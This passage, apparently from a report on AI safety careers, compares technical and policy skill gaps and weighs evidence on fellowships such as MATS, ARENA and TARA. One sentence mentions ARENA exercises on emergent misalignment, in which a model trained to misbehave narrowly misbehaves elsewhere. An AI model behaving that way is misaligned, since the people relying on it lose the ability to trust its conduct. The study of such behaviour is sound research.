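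Knowledge of the task made more difference. Users whom Claude rated as novices at their task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert in this sense if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow.

The study has weaknesses as evidence about research. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Lawyers may ask for simpler programs than engineers do. Claude also judged users' expertise partly by who corrected whom, so people may look more expert when a session is going well. Most importantly, code can pass its tests and still give the wrong answer to a research question.

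Suppose Grace, a policy specialist, uses an agent to compare two models. She sends each model 100 requests for help with dangerous chemistry. The agent's program treats a refusal as a failed request and leaves it out of the results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 10 |
| Harmless answers | 30 | 78 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 12 |
| Harmful share of all requests | 10% | 12% |
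| Harmful share without refusals | 25% | 13% |

The program runs without an error, but it makes model A look about twice as dangerous as model B when model A is slightly safer. Grace could catch this without reading any code by asking how many answers went into each percentage.

Liu argues in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* that people from non-technical fields bring useful perspectives but also more experiments that aren't robust. Their code may be a script that draws one graph and uses file locations that exist only on their own computer. A policy specialist is also less likely than a software engineer to ask which version of each library a coding agent installed. If the agent installs the latest versions and nobody records them, a colleague who repeats the experiment six months later may get a different result and not know why.

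A careful person with little programming experience can therefore run small tests of public models, preferably with an engineer to check the set-up. But *How to be an AI safety research engineer* points out that programmes such as ARENA and MATS often hold coding interviews that applicants have to pass without AI, even though people in the field now write code with it all the time. Tomasz would probably pass such an interview and Grace would probably fail it, even when applying for projects on which both would mainly direct agents.

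### What technical candidates don't know about government

In governance, the main skill gap MATS heard about was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy.

Owen, for instance, might want the US government to make companies test their models before release. He writes ten good pages about the tests and sends them to a federal agency. Grace, who spent six years on the staff of a Senate committee, would first ask whether the agency has the power to require them. An agency can impose rules on companies only where Congress has given it authority, and it usually has to publish a draft rule and consider comments first. The president can direct agencies in using their powers but can't give them new ones. If the power doesn't exist, Owen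 should send congressional staff a two-page version of the proposal before their committee starts amending a relevant bill.

Owen could learn those rules in an afternoon, but it would take him longer to learn which senator from the other party might support the bill, or which clause to give up in return. MATS's interviewees thought people pick up this kind of knowledge only by working in or near government. They recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they considered far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation.

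Other employers also want policy experience. Leaders told 80,000 Hours that people who have it are hard to find, and BlueDot describes the ideal policy lead as someone who has worked directly with government and knows how to get a document to the right person. There is less evidence about these jobs than about technical ones, because MATS held fewer interviews about governance.

One grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* doubts that experience in political advocacy is so valuable. Feedback in policy work is slow and unclear, so advocates often don't know which of their actions helped, and they disagree strongly about it. This is a fair reason to distrust an experienced lobbyist's opinion about which law would reduce the risk most, but a weaker reason not to hire someone who knows how to get a law passed.

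### Posts that need both

Some jobs require both technical and political knowledge. MATS reports demand for people who can carry out a broad AI safety idea inside government, which includes explaining it to colleagues with no technical background.

Suppose, for example, that a draft rule requires companies to test a model on each dangerous task ten times. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts will miss the danger about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), while 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. Someone has to notice this and also know whether the regulator can demand the companies' records, because requiring more attempts will make little difference if it can't.

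People with both policy experience and technical knowledge are rare partly because each requirement shrinks the pool of candidates. If one candidate in ten has worked in government, one in ten understands how to test models, and one in three can work in the right city, only about one in 300 meets all three conditions, assuming the conditions are unrelated. An employer that can afford two salaries could instead hire an engineer and a former official to work together.

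Location matters more in policy than in research. People who work on US policy mostly have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and those who work on EU policy usually have to be in Brussels. Policy experience also transfers between places less easily than programming skills like Tomasz's. Grace's six years in the Senate, for example, would be of limited use in the European Parliament.

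Citizenship rules can favour engineers too. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. For non-technical roles, it must follow civil service nationality rules, which candidates can meet through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status, among other ways. An American engineer could therefore join the institute, while an American policy analyst generally couldn't unless she had already settled in the UK. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that the few opportunities open to people worldwide are for technical candidates.

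One exception, according to an AI-written summary on Effective Altruism's website, is a post at the institute working alongside machine-learning researchers, virologists and policy specialists. It is reserved for UK nationals and requires at least three days a week in London. Security clearance also depends on how long someone has lived in the UK. The careers page lists two or more years of recent residence as the usual minimum for SC clearance, but the security engineer's advert lists five, so a recent arrival should check with the institute before ruling out a post.

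## Does retraining close the gap?

Marta could learn to train a neural network in a few weeks, and a fellowship could give her a finished project and a mentor who will vouch for her. But none of these programmes lasts long enough to make her an experienced engineer. Most people who complete the best-known fellowships go on to work in AI safety, though nobody has established how many would have done so without the fellowship.

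### What the programmes teach

The shortest bootcamps mainly provide context on AI safety. ML4Good runs eight-day residential courses with a technical track and a track for governance and strategy. *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* reports that the course gave its author working knowledge, new contacts and time to think about what to do next, but not expertise. It recommends the course to people in mid-career without a machine-learning background, but describes it as too broad for anyone who already wants to do alignment research in depth.

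ARENA teaches machine-learning technique. Participants program in pairs, with teaching assistants on call, and much of the work is rebuilding what researchers have already built. In 2026 ARENA added exercises on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave elsewhere. Marta could therefore practise almost exactly the experiment on cheating that a safety team might give her, but she would have only a week for her own project.

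Fellowships give people much more practice at research. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor over four months. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing. Owen would have to decide which experiment to run next, which he has rarely done. But a senior researcher would already have judged the question worth asking, so Owen would get less practice at choosing questions, the hardest part of research taste.

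A fellowship also helps people prove what they can do. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents said the programme had increased their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that alumni credit connections and CVs more than skills, but skills come top in its own table. Alumni evidently value both the training and the credential, though a credential can help someone get a job without making them better at it.

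### What the programmes report

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 just before the course and again on the last day.

| | ARENA 7.0 (early 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 26 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Testing language models | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
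| Estimated time to learn the material alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

These ratings measure confidence as well as skill. A better test would be to give participants similar tasks before and after the course and have someone else mark them. Still, the summer participants' ratings suggest that they learned to do specific tasks. Their confidence in building a DQN, a standard program that learns from rewards, rose from 3.3 to 7.9, much more than their rating for reinforcement learning as a whole. They had probably learned to do the exercises and discovered how much of the subject they still didn't know.

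Some of them also told ARENA they wanted more guidance on what makes a test of a model strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Tomasz, the payments engineer, would need the same help to judge whether the three-point difference he found in lying was meaningful.

ARENA covers in four weeks what participants thought would take them nine or ten weeks alone. One participant thought the course's structure and motivation mattered more than its speed, because without them the studying might never have happened.

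Few participants had found jobs through ARENA by the time their course ended. At the end of ARENA 7.0, four people were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, one of them as a direct result of the course. After ARENA 8.0, six people had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them because of their time at ARENA. ARENA counts those two as "counterfactual placements", although neither had been offered a job yet. Four people had full-time safety jobs at the end of ARENA's autumn 2024 course, and some of them may also have had offers before it began.

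Fellowships report much higher placement rates. MATS reports a rate of 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. In a 2024 survey of people who had attended its first four programmes, the rate was 78%, with 49% in an alignment job or internship and 29% doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers may do valuable work, but they haven't necessarily met any employer's standard.

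Only 72 people answered that survey, which MATS says was 46% of alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in total. Of the 72, 56 worked on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't answer worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who are happy with their careers are probably more likely to respond. The 2025 alumni survey is no more reliable here, because its table implies that about 80% of respondents worked at a leading AI company, which is hard to believe.

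In 2024, 36 MATS fellows stayed on for a four-month extension, and MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Eleven worked full time on AI safety, and three had no work. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do safety work at a leading AI company and was now doing it. In an earlier survey of 16 fellows at the end of the extension, when they had spent more than six months in the programme, most were worried about their technical readiness or about requirements such as three to five years of engineering experience.

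Anthropic's figures are simpler to interpret. Over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% joined the company full time, which Anthropic knows because it hired them. The fellowship is clearly a good route to a job at Anthropic. But Anthropic selected these people as fellows before hiring them, and it might have hired some of them directly without the fellowship.

### How a useless fellowship could place 80% of its fellows

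Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places in a fellowship. A hundred of them are so well prepared and determined that 90% will be working in AI safety within two years, whether or not they get a place. The other 900 each have a 10% chance. The fellowship is fairly good at picking strong applicants, but it teaches them nothing and doesn't change anyone's chances.

| | Strong applicants | Other applicants | Later work in AI safety | Share |
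|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 44 | 6 | 40 | 80% |
| The 50 who came closest to getting in | 40 | 10 | 37 | 74% |
| All other applicants | 16 | 884 | 103 | 11% |

About 40 of the accepted applicants (44 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1), or 80%, enter the field, compared with about 15% of the 950 rejected applicants. The programme has no effect, but comparing those two rates would suggest that it raised people's chances by 65 percentage points. The applicants who narrowly missed out are a much better comparison group. They do almost as well as the fellows, and the six-point gap arises only because the fellowship picked slightly stronger applicants.

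Ryan Kidd of MATS gives a reason to doubt that real fellowships are like this: people who could immediately get a job at a leading safety organisation would presumably take it, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige. That is plausible for many fellows, but some might have got the same job a year later without MATS. The six ARENA participants with job offers also show that people will attend a course for reasons other than finding work.

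In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people this motivated would probably have entered the field without the programme. But they may have been willing to take part unpaid because they expected to learn a lot, so the 30% figure isn't enough to tell whether they needed the programme to enter the field.

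### Attempts to measure what training adds

Thomas-Walters checked how 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and the Anthropic fellowship, report their results. None had published a comparison between participants and people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. At least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

Most programmes ask participants what difference the programme made. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers obscures how likely respondents thought this was, since someone who saw a one-in-five chance could have answered "possibly".

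The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor, commissioned a more careful assessment. Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up the careers of 101 participants and found 21 who first published on AI safety after the camp, not counting work from their camp projects. After setting aside people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they counted eight whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

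The assessment of the camp estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. That share is far below the placement rates that fellowships advertise, although the camp takes people at an earlier stage. The estimate depends on judgements about individual careers. Yagudin and another director of the firm that did the assessment are former participants.

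Rejected applicants provide a firmer baseline. Future Academy, a six-month programme for people new to effective altruism, surveyed the 30 best applicants it had turned down, and 14 replied. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92% of fellows and 71% of these respondents had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good. The groups are tiny and the programme was not specifically about AI safety, but the comparison suggests that many fellows might have made such changes without the programme.

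The best evidence that career programmes can work comes from outside AI safety. Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women*, studied two Polish programmes for women who wanted jobs in technology. In the first, each mentor chose two applicants and was randomly assigned one of them. Four months after the programme, 42% of the women with a mentor had a technology job, compared with 29% of those without. In the second, which cost about $15 a person, women completed assignments based on real business problems and could show the work to employers. Four months later, 29% of them had a technology job, compared with 20% of applicants randomly denied a place. Both effects lasted at least a year.

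Mentoring therefore helped, but about seven in ten of the mentored women who found technology jobs would have found them anyway (29 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.69). Mentors also tended to choose women who were likely to succeed without them. Athey and Palikot estimate that a programme could roughly double its effect by choosing the applicants who would gain most. In the mentoring programme, these included women without a technical degree and those who had worked for more than five years. If anything similar holds in AI safety, fellowships may be giving their best mentors to the people who need them least. This is a reason to run a similar study in AI safety, since a technology job in Poland is very different from a research post and the result may not carry over.

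Several commenters on Thomas-Walters's post discussed whether MATS should try a lottery among its best applicants. Kidd was reluctant because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, the top mentors only want to work with the best fellows, and he thinks there may be only a few years before AI matches people at most tasks. He also said the programme's main aim is to get people into the field faster, so a study that counted only whether they entered it would miss some of the benefit.

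Thomas-Walters's own proposal does not require a lottery. Programmes already have scores for past applicants, so they could compare how many people just above and just below the cutoff were working full time on AI safety eighteen months later. Most of the outcomes are on LinkedIn, though programmes would need consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

Such a study would need a lot of people. If 80% of 60 accepted applicants and 65% of 60 near misses entered the field, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points. With 300 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 7 points. Few programmes are that large, so several would have to combine their data.

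Even then, the study would measure the benefit only for people near the cutoff. A commenter who selects participants for ML4Good said that it runs its bootcamps mostly for the best three people in each group, who could not be compared with similar applicants who were rejected. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either way, a funder could use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to decide whether a programme is worth having.

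Programmes may also help employers even when they teach nothing, because a small organisation with no recruiter can save weeks by considering people MATS has already screened. But a fellow who gets a job may have beaten an equally good applicant to it. This matters most in junior research, where qualified applicants are plentiful and training one more adds little. Training adds a worker when it prepares someone for a post that would otherwise stay empty.

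### Part-time courses and mid-career help

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is for people who can't leave their jobs or families for a month. Its first course ran on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, using ARENA's materials. Each week, participants covered about one day of the ARENA course and studied for another three and a half hours at home. The full ARENA course would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so TARA left out reinforcement learning.

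TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. On average, they put their chance of completing the material alone at 42%. If they were right, about eleven of them would not have finished without TARA. The course cost AU$18,880, or about AU$1,700 for each of those eleven, although volunteers did much of the work and the venues were free. By the time of TARA's report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three others had part-time AI safety jobs based on their projects. Those are modest results, but TARA was much less selective than ARENA.

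Tomasz could take such a course without leaving the bank. Farida would already know most of the material. She needs context, contacts and a reason to move, and career services come closer to offering those. Successif and High Impact Professionals both work with experienced people who want to change careers. *Make your high-impact career pivot* advertises a four-day online bootcamp, on weekdays or over two weekends, with individual feedback on people's plans and talks by professionals who left careers in technology, government and business. The bootcamp also covers pandemics and global development, so some of the people it helps will end up in other fields. Judging its value for AI safety would require knowing how many participants were in safety jobs a year later, and how many similar people got such jobs without it.

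### What employers want programmes to change

The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 suggested several reforms, including giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase in which they propose changes and colleagues review them. This would address a real lack of skill, since neither Marta nor Owen has ever worked in code that other people depend on. But senior engineers would have to spend time reviewing the changes.

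Open-source projects are a cheaper way to show practical skill. Some TARA participants wrote new tests for Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing program, and employers can look at that work. The Polish trial gives some reason to expect this to help, because its $15 programme was a response to hiring managers' complaints that women's applications lacked practical experience or clear signs of practical skill.

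Employers also want mentors to write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This could help a good researcher who lacks a well-known referee, though it wouldn't make anyone a better researcher. Mentors may give a fellow the same mark in every category, as they largely do in MATS's own ratings, or praise everyone once they know that employers will read the results. Specific questions would help, such as how often the fellow dropped an experiment without being told to, or where the fellow ranks among those the mentor has supervised.

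Four-week work trials, another of the suggestions, would also help employers find good people rather than train them, and would leave fellows less time to finish any research. A trial could show whether Marta can find her way around an organisation's code, and let her make up for a CV that is mostly topology. It would reveal much less about independence, which employers say is often still unclear after three months. The four-month MATS extension is a better test of whether Owen can work alone than four weeks of close supervision, because mentors usually spend less time with fellows during the extension.
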